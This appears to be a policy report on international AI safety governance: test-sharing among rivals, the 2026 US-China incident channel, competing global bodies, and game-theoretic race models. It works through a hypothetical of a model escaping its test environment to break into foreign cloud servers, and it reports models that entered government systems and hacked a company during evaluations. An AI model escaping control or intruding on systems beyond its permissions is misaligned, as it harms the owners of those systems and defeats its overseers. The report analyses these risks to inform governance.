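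Companies like vague commitments, which leave them room to bargain and change their minds. Mengesha accepts this objection but argues that disclosure alone, without any legal duty to act, might still improve coordination. That seems plausible within one country, where a regulator could reward companies for filing good plans, for example with access to public computing power. But no authority has that kind of influence over both American and Chinese developers.

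### What rivals can safely share

A more basic worry for governments that distrust each other is that working together on safety could help the other side. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four risks. Joint research might make AI more capable everywhere, because some safety techniques, such as training models on human feedback, also improve performance. It might help the rival in particular to catch up. It might also reveal secrets, or give one side a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a back door in software the two built together.

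Historical examples suggest when rivals can safely share safety techniques. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. Many AI safety techniques can't be explained without revealing something important about the system they protect, because they can't be separated from it so neatly.

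Bucknall and colleagues examine four areas of research and find two that look particularly suitable for rivals to work on together: verifying what another party is doing with AI, and shared protocols. They assess only the risks of cooperation, not its benefits, so an area could be safe to work on together without being very useful. Cooperation between American and Chinese researchers is already common. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-author.

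Tests for biological weapons are harder to share, because a good set of questions shows which steps experts regard as difficult, and the correct answers are more dangerous still. Bucknall and colleagues warn that such tests involve national security information that could leak to the other side. The Network's published exercises have covered fraud, leaks of personal data and public hacking puzzles rather than biology. UK AISI reported after the Seoul meeting that Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold sensitive material on hacking and on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Secrecy also helps keep the questions out of training data, where they would inflate a model's score.

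However, secrecy conflicts with the principle that others should be able to repeat a test. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, reports that the members agree on repeatability but haven't settled what to share.

As a compromise, the United States and China could share their testing procedure and results but keep their questions secret. They could agree on how many experts should write a set of questions, how to grade the answers and how many attempts to allow, and then each could test its own models. This wouldn't teach either country anything about the other's weapons knowledge, but neither could be sure that the other's questions were hard enough or that it had reported its results honestly. GPS and Galileo negotiators dealt with a similar problem over M-code by relying on security agreements, which China doesn't have with the United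 States.

### Different rules that work together

Several recent papers argue that governments can keep different AI laws as long as the laws are compatible. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) calls this regulatory interoperability, meaning deliberate overlap and consistency between rules. Two countries might, for example, write the same technical standard into otherwise different laws. The paper cites a collection of more than 1,400 international standards related to AI and argues that companies struggle to work out which rules apply to them. Better overlap would make it easier for new companies to enter a market and harder for international ones to seek out the weakest regulator. Google's charitable arm funded the work, and Google would gain from simpler rules, but so would smaller companies with fewer lawyers.

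*Position* (2026), a paper whose subtitle calls for "ISO-like interoperability protocols, not just laws", proposes a technical layer beneath national law, consisting of a standard, machine-readable description of an AI system's risks. For instance, a developer could fill in one file about a model, and European and Chinese regulators could each apply their own rules to it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes something similar for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Developers would build them from standard parts, selecting the ones that a particular country requires.

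A common file format for AI risk resembles a receiver that can handle both GPS and BeiDou signals despite their different waveforms. But the satellite operators had shared physical units, while a common format doesn't ensure that the numbers in it mean the same thing. The British score of 73.3 and the American score of 82.7 for the same model would both fit in the same field. Agreeing on test methods is probably harder than agreeing on a format. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* warns that without standard methods of testing, others will find the evidence hard to check or reproduce.

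*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests regular updates to standards and mutual recognition, in which governments accept each other's rules as good enough. If governments accepted each other's test results in the same way, developers would not have to repeat the same work in every country, but each government would have to trust the foreign testers. The Network's members might be able to trust each other's testers, since they have already shared code and corrected each other's mistakes.

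Mutual recognition within a small group could also become a trade barrier. If the Network's members accepted only each other's tests, companies from China or India would have to pay for a second round of testing before selling in members' markets, even if their models were just as safe. *Position* warns more generally that safety standards can strengthen the largest companies and shut out small firms and those from poorer countries. It recommends standards that are open, cheap to apply and easy to extend. Satellite navigation offers some support for open standards, since patent claims on the European signal design gave China a reason to develop its own version.

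Involving more countries in writing the tests also helps. Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks to the agent exercise, some of which mentioned M-Pesa, a mobile payment service widely used there. A test written only in Washington or Brussels might have missed that kind of fraud. For the Hindi version, Singapore's team replaced M-Pesa with an Indian service, Airtel Money.

Governments might find it easier to agree on how to classify accidents than on when to block a model. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* uses the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale as an example. The scale rates nuclear accidents from 1 to 7 so that governments and the public can quickly understand their severity. Mengesha points out that AI incidents are harder to classify. For example, a hacking incident might disable a biology laboratory's safety systems, and psychological harm to users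 can build up gradually. But even a rough scale could help governments with incompatible laws, because rating an incident doesn't commit them to any particular response.

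## The US–China channel for AI incidents and the competing international bodies

On 25 September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. China confirmed it the next day. Because China is outside the network of institutes that compare their AI tests, the channel and the talks attached to it are the main way the two strongest AI powers deal with each other directly on safety. Neither government is known to have opened the channel by early December. By then, other international bodies were competing for parts of the same work.

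### How trade negotiators came to discuss AI accidents

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, with little result. The subject came up again around President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said then that he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead in AI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He planned to start from American practices and values and "roll those out to the world". In September he was still warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to Gonzalez (2026), *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*.

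Within two weeks of that warning, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). AI was one item in an eighth round of talks that also covered tariffs and investment.

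This gave AI safety a regular meeting between senior officials who already knew each other. But it tied the talks to a trade truce that the two presidents extended by only two months in September, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If the truce collapsed, the AI talks could easily stop too.

Xi Jinping was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of the 24th, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts the post with Bessent's proposal and with Xi's statement at the White House that day that AI must always stay under human control. Trump may have been more accommodating in private. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026), he told Xi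 that AI concerned the future of humanity and that their countries should cooperate more on it.

### Two texts and two names

The American version of the agreement is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese one in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). They are nearly identical on AI:

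| | White House | China's Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning line | Communication channel for SI incidents | Communication channel for AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text doesn't use the term. For now the White House seems to mean AI in general, but if the term came to mean only systems more capable than people, the American version could exclude many of the accidents worth reporting.

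In New York, Bessent had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security, but both texts cover "incidents" without qualification. That could make the channel broader, or the negotiators may have been unable to agree on a limit and left it for later.

The Chinese statement also says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The governments could then have two lines of communication, with no public rule on which to use if an AI system did something that looked like a military attack.

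### What the design leaves open

Bessent gave the fullest description of the channel in a speech in New York on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that either nation could use it to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving "its models". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his warning that the two governments should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

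A week after the speech, the public statements didn't define a serious incident or specify who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China had not publicly listed testing or human judgement as topics, so those may have been only American plans. EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

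In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The channel lacks much of what the Cold War arrangement included. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. The two governments already had a direct line to use for these notifications.

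AI incidents are harder to classify than nuclear ones, so the two governments would have to choose a threshold for reporting them. A low threshold would fill the channel with trivial reports, while a high one might delay a warning until the damage was already obvious.

A line is also useful only if both governments are willing to answer it. They had a means of contact when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, but China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart that day, according to the Pentagon.

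### A hypothetical alert

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model on a Saturday. At 02:00 the model escapes its test environment and breaks into a cloud provider's servers in Hangzhou, looking for more computing power. The company's engineers notice at 08:00 and stop the test. At 10:00 the Chinese provider finds signs of an intrusion from the United States. The scenario and all its times are hypothetical.

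With no agreed procedure, the company's lawyers take an hour and a half to decide which agency to call. Officials then spend two hours discussing whether an intrusion without visible damage is "serious", and half an hour drafting a message. China receives it at 12:00, two hours after the provider found the intrusion. By then Chinese security officials may suspect American spies, and the message looks like an excuse a spy agency would invent after being caught.

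Now suppose the two governments have agreed that any unauthorised entry into the other country's systems counts as an incident, and that an American duty officer is available all weekend. The company calls at 08:15 and the alert goes out at 08:45, 75 minutes before the provider discovers the entry. The same message is now much more believable, because a government running a secret operation would have little reason to reveal it before anyone had noticed.

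The alert also has to contain something the Chinese side can check. The Americans could list the servers the model entered, the addresses it came from, and the minute the test stopped. The provider could compare these details with its own records without having to trust anyone in Washington. It would also want to know how the model got in so it could fix the weakness, but explaining that might reveal what the model can do, or hand over a technique that works on American servers too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited, nonsensitive technical information. The list of servers and times would probably qualify, but the method of entry might not.

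The person receiving the alert must be able to act on it. Trade officials created the channel, but a commerce ministry official may not know whom to call at a provider in Hangzhou on a Saturday. The provider needs to disconnect the affected machines in case the model left a program running. Any such program can keep running while ministries pass the alert along.

China's response to an American alert would affect whether the United States sends another. If Beijing published the first one and demanded compensation, American officials would be slower to admit the next accident. The governments could agree to keep prompt alerts confidential for a period and to treat late ones less generously, but neither has announced such a rule.

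The channel would help less with a widely available Chinese model. If criminals in a third country downloaded one and used it to attack American hospitals, China's government might not know about it. Bessent has complained about "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks, so the incidents that worry Washington most may be ones that Beijing cannot report.

The US–China channel also connects only two governments, so it would not have warned the victims of two incidents involving OpenAI's models in 2026. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. That summer, OpenAI's models also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

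### Did the November round take place?

It isn't clear that the promised AI dialogue took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for it separate from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue, and Trump and Xi did discuss AI there. But neither government is known to have reported a session of the dialogue or the opening of the channel. Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

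BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on managing AI safety. It gave no details of the guardrails, and according to the report, Trump said he and Xi hadn't gone into a specific definition of superintelligence. Without confirmation from either government, the report is weak evidence that they agreed on any rules.

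On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The second wording would leave smaller actions to machines. The new understanding is wider than the one President Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, which was that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new one will work, as Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

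The promise to keep a person involved in launching an attack also doesn't settle anything about the channel, because it doesn't help with an accident at a company, where nobody decided to attack.

### Global rules and chips

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, accepted the dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

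A warning channel doesn't oblige a company to change a model or delay its release, which may be why the two governments could agree on it. The difficulty is getting companies to tell their own governments what happened. Anthropic promised in June to report malicious use of its models, but that doesn't cover a model that escapes from a test, because no malicious user is involved. To get reliable alerts, Washington would probably have to require companies to report such accidents, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

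The dispute over chips is a more serious obstacle. One of Xi's main requests in September was that the US loosen its export controls. Instead, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened them, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy, and that China was ordering few of them. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips among the big unresolved disputes, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the détente.

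Bessent said that AI competition would not affect the military understanding, but he also called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If the United States treats keeping China behind as a safety measure, Chinese officials have some reason to wonder whether its other safety measures serve the same purpose. They could also delay work on the channel to get concessions on chips, though that would also delay warnings that China might need.

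### The Security Council debate

Pakistan's foreign minister voiced a similar suspicion at the UN Security Council on 23 September, the day Xi arrived in Washington. He warned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as an attack on American chip controls, or on rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones.

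Pakistan has a stake in the matter because it is a founding member of a new AI organisation led by China. But the June shut-off of Claude, which Washington had justified on security grounds, gave the warning a recent basis. The chip controls fit the complaint less well, since Washington defends them mostly as a way to stay ahead of China.

The heads of the leading American AI companies asked the council for more than a bilateral line. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted governments to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting. He also said his company had slowed its development before and would do so again.

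Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, took a view closer to Pakistan's. When his staff tried to use closed American models to defend against the OpenAI hack, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model. He argued that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. Each of the three executives recommended rules that would suit his own company. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's depend on closed ones.

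### What the other bodies can do

China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China has presented the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating it. This mainly calls for frontier developers to give others access to their technology. The organisation would put little pressure on American laboratories, whose government isn't a member. Chinese laboratories already publish many of their best models, so China can offer its partners something useful while giving up little more than it already does.

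The United Nations General Assembly created two newer bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. It publishes an annual report on the risks, opportunities and effects of AI. The report must be relevant to policy but cannot recommend any. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and researchers. Neither body can order a developer to do anything, and both exclude military AI.

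The panel may still be useful because it is separate from any one government's tests. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has co-chaired it, told the Security Council that the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". Xi used similar language a day later at the White House. Agreeing to such a general phrase commits a government to very little, but if the panel could specify what evidence would demonstrate control, governments would have something more definite to debate.

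Britain made the most recent proposal on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" under which nations would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. If governments enforced them, disclosure and independent checks would require more of frontier developers than anything in the US–China texts. The compact has no members yet. Britain intends to pursue it in 2027 as president of the G20, which includes both the United States and China.

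The G20 includes the governments Britain needs, but agreement there will be difficult. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reports, and the group normally works by consensus. Britain could drop the compact's stronger demands to keep the United States in, or sign it with a smaller group. A compact without the United States would still affect American companies selling in the countries that joined, if those countries turned its principles into law.

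### Could the bodies use each other's work?

The three arrangements can coexist most easily where their purposes differ. The UN panel assesses evidence, the Chinese-led organisation shares technology, and the US–China channel is supposed to carry urgent warnings. A government could take part in all three without contradicting itself, as China does. Members of the Chinese-led organisation could also cite the panel's findings without accepting American or British rules, since they already belong to the UN.

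Duplication seems most likely in incident reporting. The US–China channel needs quick, confidential messages between two governments, the Manchester Compact calls for disclosure, and Amodei wants a global alert system. If each defines an incident differently, a company could face three sets of questions about one accident while its engineers were still trying to stop it. A short common form could prevent this. It might record the model, when the incident began, which countries it affected, whether it was ongoing, and whom to contact. Each body could then decide how much to publish.

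The Australian case shows why governments other than those of the US and China would need to receive such a form. With a global system, OpenAI could have sent one report and the Australian government would have received it. The arrangements of 2026 would have left Australia dependent on the company or American officials to tell it.

Recognising each other's safety tests would be harder. A body with few frontier developers among its members has to rely on outsiders for much of the evidence. If it suspects them of trying to deny it technology, it will be reluctant to accept a finding that a model is too dangerous to share. Its own testers might reach the same conclusion, but they would first need access to the model, which the developer could refuse on safety grounds. Letting a few experts from countries like Pakistan test the model under supervision would provide that access without releasing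 the model. Those countries could also check whether a refusal to share it was really about safety.

The rivalry will probably divide the field more over access than over evidence. The satellite operators' committee has survived similar rivalries partly because attendance requires little of its members. The AI bodies can last on the same terms. But the United States and China have so far promised each other only a phone line, while Britain's compact and Amodei's plan for verification would both have governments give up some secrecy.

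## What the navigation and AI cases share and where they differ

States that built their own satellite navigation systems and states that now want their own AI have mostly shared the worry that another government could withdraw a service they depend on. An extra satellite constellation makes users less likely to lose navigation altogether. An extra frontier developer likewise makes users less likely to lose access to AI, but it also adds one more place where a worldwide accident could start. Agreements to prevent such an accident are harder to keep and to check than agreements about satellite signals.

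| | Satellite navigation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Fear of denial, military need, prestige, industry | The same, plus the leaders' hope of a decisive advantage |
| What states duplicate | Nearly the whole system | Often only models or data centres, using imported chips |
| Gain from cooperating | Better positions for users straight away | Fewer accidents, which are hard to count |
| What outsiders can observe | Every signal a satellite broadcasts | Released models, but little of the training |
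| Who decides | The government (or the EU) that runs each system | Companies, governments, and anyone who has downloaded an open model |

According to *The Great AI Game* (Späth 2026), an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, the extra motive applies only to the United States and China. Späth thinks these two countries are in a real race, in which the lead could help decide who dominates the world. Other countries are in a different contest, because they can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building a frontier model. Satellite navigation never had a race of the first kind. China gained a great deal by completing BeiDou, but it would not have gained much more by finishing a month before Europe completed Galileo.

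### When one failure is enough

Suppose each system has a 2% chance of failing badly in a given year. This figure is only an illustration, and nobody has measured it for either technology. If two satellite systems fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. A user who can receive both is therefore 50 times less likely to be left without navigation than a user with only one.

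Now suppose that the 2% is the chance that an AI developer causes a disaster with worldwide effects. A failure by any one developer is then enough to cause the disaster. With two developers, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%. With six, it is 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11.4%. To keep the total at 2%, each of the six would have to cut its own risk to about 0.34%.

The results change if the failures have a common cause. In the middle row of this table, half of each system's risk comes from something that would bring down all of them together, and the rest is independent:

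| | Both of two fail | At least one of two fails | At least one of six fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.04% | 3.96% | 11.4% |
| Half the risk shared | 1.01% | 2.99% | 6.9% |
| All the risk shared | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Shared causes of failure are bad for navigation because they remove the protection a second system was supposed to give. For example, a jammer can disrupt GPS, Galileo and BeiDou on the frequency they share. For AI, shared causes reduce the chance that at least one model goes wrong, but they make it more likely that several go wrong at once, when people would most need a working alternative.

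National AI systems draw on the same worldwide data, chip suppliers and open-source software, as Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI*. The Emirati model K2 Think started from a version of China's Qwen, so it could have inherited a flaw from Qwen. The true figures for AI probably lie between the top and bottom rows, though it's impossible to say where.

Most AI failures aren't worldwide disasters. When an OpenAI model got into an Australian health statistics service in 2026, the damage was limited. The 11.4% would apply only to accidents that cross borders and nobody can contain, such as an escaped model that keeps copying itself. For ordinary loss of service, AI resembles navigation. When the Claude models went offline in June, users could switch to other companies' models, so a second supplier was as useful as a second constellation would be in a navigation outage.

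The calculation also assumes that each developer's risk stays at 2% however many there are. Competition could make all of them less careful.

### Agreements that keep themselves

Suppose that GPS and Galileo each have to choose between two designs for an open signal. GPS slightly prefers design A and Galileo slightly prefers design B, but both do much better if they match, because manufacturers can then build one cheap receiver for both. In this table of invented payoffs, the first number in each cell is for GPS and the second is for Galileo:

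| | Galileo uses A | Galileo uses B |
|---|---|---|
| GPS uses A | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| GPS uses B | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Once both have settled on A, switching alone would cut GPS's payoff from 4 to 1 and Galileo's from 3 to 1. Neither has a reason to cheat, so the agreement needs no inspectors or penalties. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give the everyday example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than alone. They may argue about where to go, but once they have chosen, neither will leave for the other shop.

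The table describes only the open signals. For China, moving its encrypted signal away from Europe's might have been a real sacrifice.

Safety can produce very different payoffs. Suppose that two countries are developing powerful AI, and that either can get ahead by testing less:

| | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Country 1 cuts safety | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

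If Country 2 is careful, Country 1 gets 4 by cutting safety and 3 by being careful. If Country 2 cuts safety, Country 1 gets 2 by doing the same and only 1 by being careful. Country 1 does better by cutting safety either way, and the same is true for Country 2, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful doesn't help by itself, because each country still gains 1 by breaking it.

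A penalty can deter violations if it's large enough and likely enough. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than 2 to outweigh the gain of 1. If they catch one in ten, it has to be more than 10. Within a country, a regulator could impose such a penalty. No court can impose one on the United States or China, so the most plausible punishment is for the other country to stop being careful too.

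That threat is much weaker if cheating stays hidden. Suppose the two countries play about ten rounds, and each abandons the agreement once it finds out that the other has broken it. A cheater gains 1 in each round until the other side finds out, and loses 1 in each round after that. If discovery takes one round, the cheater gains 1 and loses 9. If it takes six, the cheater gains 6 and loses only 4. If six rounds are enough to win a decisive advantage, the threat of retaliation may not matter at all.

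Commercial developers face similar pressure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor, and there is little evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work in the long run. Mengesha adds that whoever prepares for an accident bears the costs, though everyone benefits.

### Is AI safety really a prisoner's dilemma?

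*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that slows down for safety always loses if the other carries on. But this measure leaves out the possibility of a disaster that hurts both, which is the reason for slowing down.

Adding that possibility can change the game. Suppose both countries come to expect a loss of 1.5 each whenever at least one cuts safety. If Country 2 is careful, Country 1 now gets 3 by being careful and 2.5 by cutting safety, so it prefers to be careful. If Country 2 cuts safety, Country 1 gets 0.5 by doing the same and −0.5 by being careful. Each country now wants to do what the other does, as with the signals, but misjudging the other's intentions does much more harm.

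Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust", one of four in their model of two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they take from surveys of experts. When the states fear disaster enough, each pauses whatever the other does. When they fear disaster less than losing, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. In the remaining situation, the leader would rather pause, but the country behind sees an opportunity and races.

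In their model, a pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. Moderate doubt about how hard superintelligence is to build can also help, because neither side can then be confident that a sprint would succeed. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, so they have some stake in showing that a moratorium is realistic. But the authors concede that the conditions for one currently look limited.

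Governments' beliefs about the danger therefore matter a great deal. Those that think catastrophe is unlikely, as many middle powers do, would see the first set of safety payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma, even if the danger were real.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of how competition affects safety. In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That team's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

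A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one case, no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case the reduction adds a risk of ε, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*). If this value is above 1, the team takes every precaution.

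More teams therefore mean less safety, because each one has a smaller chance of winning anyway and so less to lose by being reckless. More enmity has the same effect. The paper also has formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, they give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
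| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this example, knowing the teams' capabilities raises the risk. If every team's capability is known, the leader can be careful when it is far ahead but has to cut safety to stay in front when a rival is close. If the teams know nothing about capabilities, none of them can tell that the race is close.

Neither result holds in every case. If enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1, two teams that know each other's capabilities have a 42% risk of disaster, compared with 56% if each knows only its own. If enmity is still 0.5 but skill matters much more than corner-cutting (µ = 5), and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

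The model and the 11.4% figure measure different things. In the model, only one AI is ever built, so extra teams add danger only by making the winner less careful. In reality, several developers build powerful AI systems, so both effects could operate together. However, the teams in the model choose their safety level once and can't negotiate, watch each other or react, while governments can do all three.

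### Hostile laggards and safer technology

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied a race between two states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI. In their model, the outcome depends heavily on how hostile the states are and how far behind the weaker one is. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But a very hostile laggard that is fairly close to the leader will gamble on an unsafe version, because that is its best chance of winning. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up.

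This makes it hard to say whether export controls that hold a rival back improve safety. Keeping a hostile country far behind might discourage it from trying, while keeping it slightly behind could be the worst option.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns that making a technology safer can increase the risk of disaster. As a hypothetical example, suppose a state chooses a cautious version of an AI system with a 5% risk of disaster over a more powerful version with a 20% risk. Researchers then cut the powerful version's risk to 12%. If the state now decides that the extra power is worth the risk and switches, its risk rises from 5% to 12%. Rivals therefore have a reason to agree on how they will use safety research, as well as to share it.

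*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues that more information makes a race more dangerous. It argues that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into speed, while one that learns it is far behind may drop out. In its model, states that know each other's capabilities usually run less risk than states that know only their own. The exception is a race in which even a small lead almost guarantees victory, and some people expect the race to advanced AI to be like this.

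Knowledge looks even more helpful when the players can respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of what is safe, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when the risk is low, and may either race or hold back when it is moderate. When the risk is high, only restraint is stable, even without a government to enforce it. Restraint is harder to sustain if the firms can hide new models until release, because a cheater can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

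Monitoring usually reveals something about both a rival's progress and its compliance with an agreement. Evidence of compliance can prevent a race, but learning that the rival is close can start one.

### More competitors, and what people do in experiments

Recent models mostly support the view that more competitors make a race riskier. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Each firm puts a larger share into speed as more firms enter, and with enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect the result to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

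In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates the length and risk of a similar race between three companies, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it outperforms human scientists in every field. Racing companies reach that point in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe. The 75% is an input taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these figures are only as reliable as that guess.

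The comparisons between policies are more useful. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, so the benefit is much smaller than under a common rule. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, reduces the risk only to 53.6%. Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on the race because it provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit.

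There is less evidence from actual people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves raised a player's own chance of a setback, up to a maximum that varied between groups.

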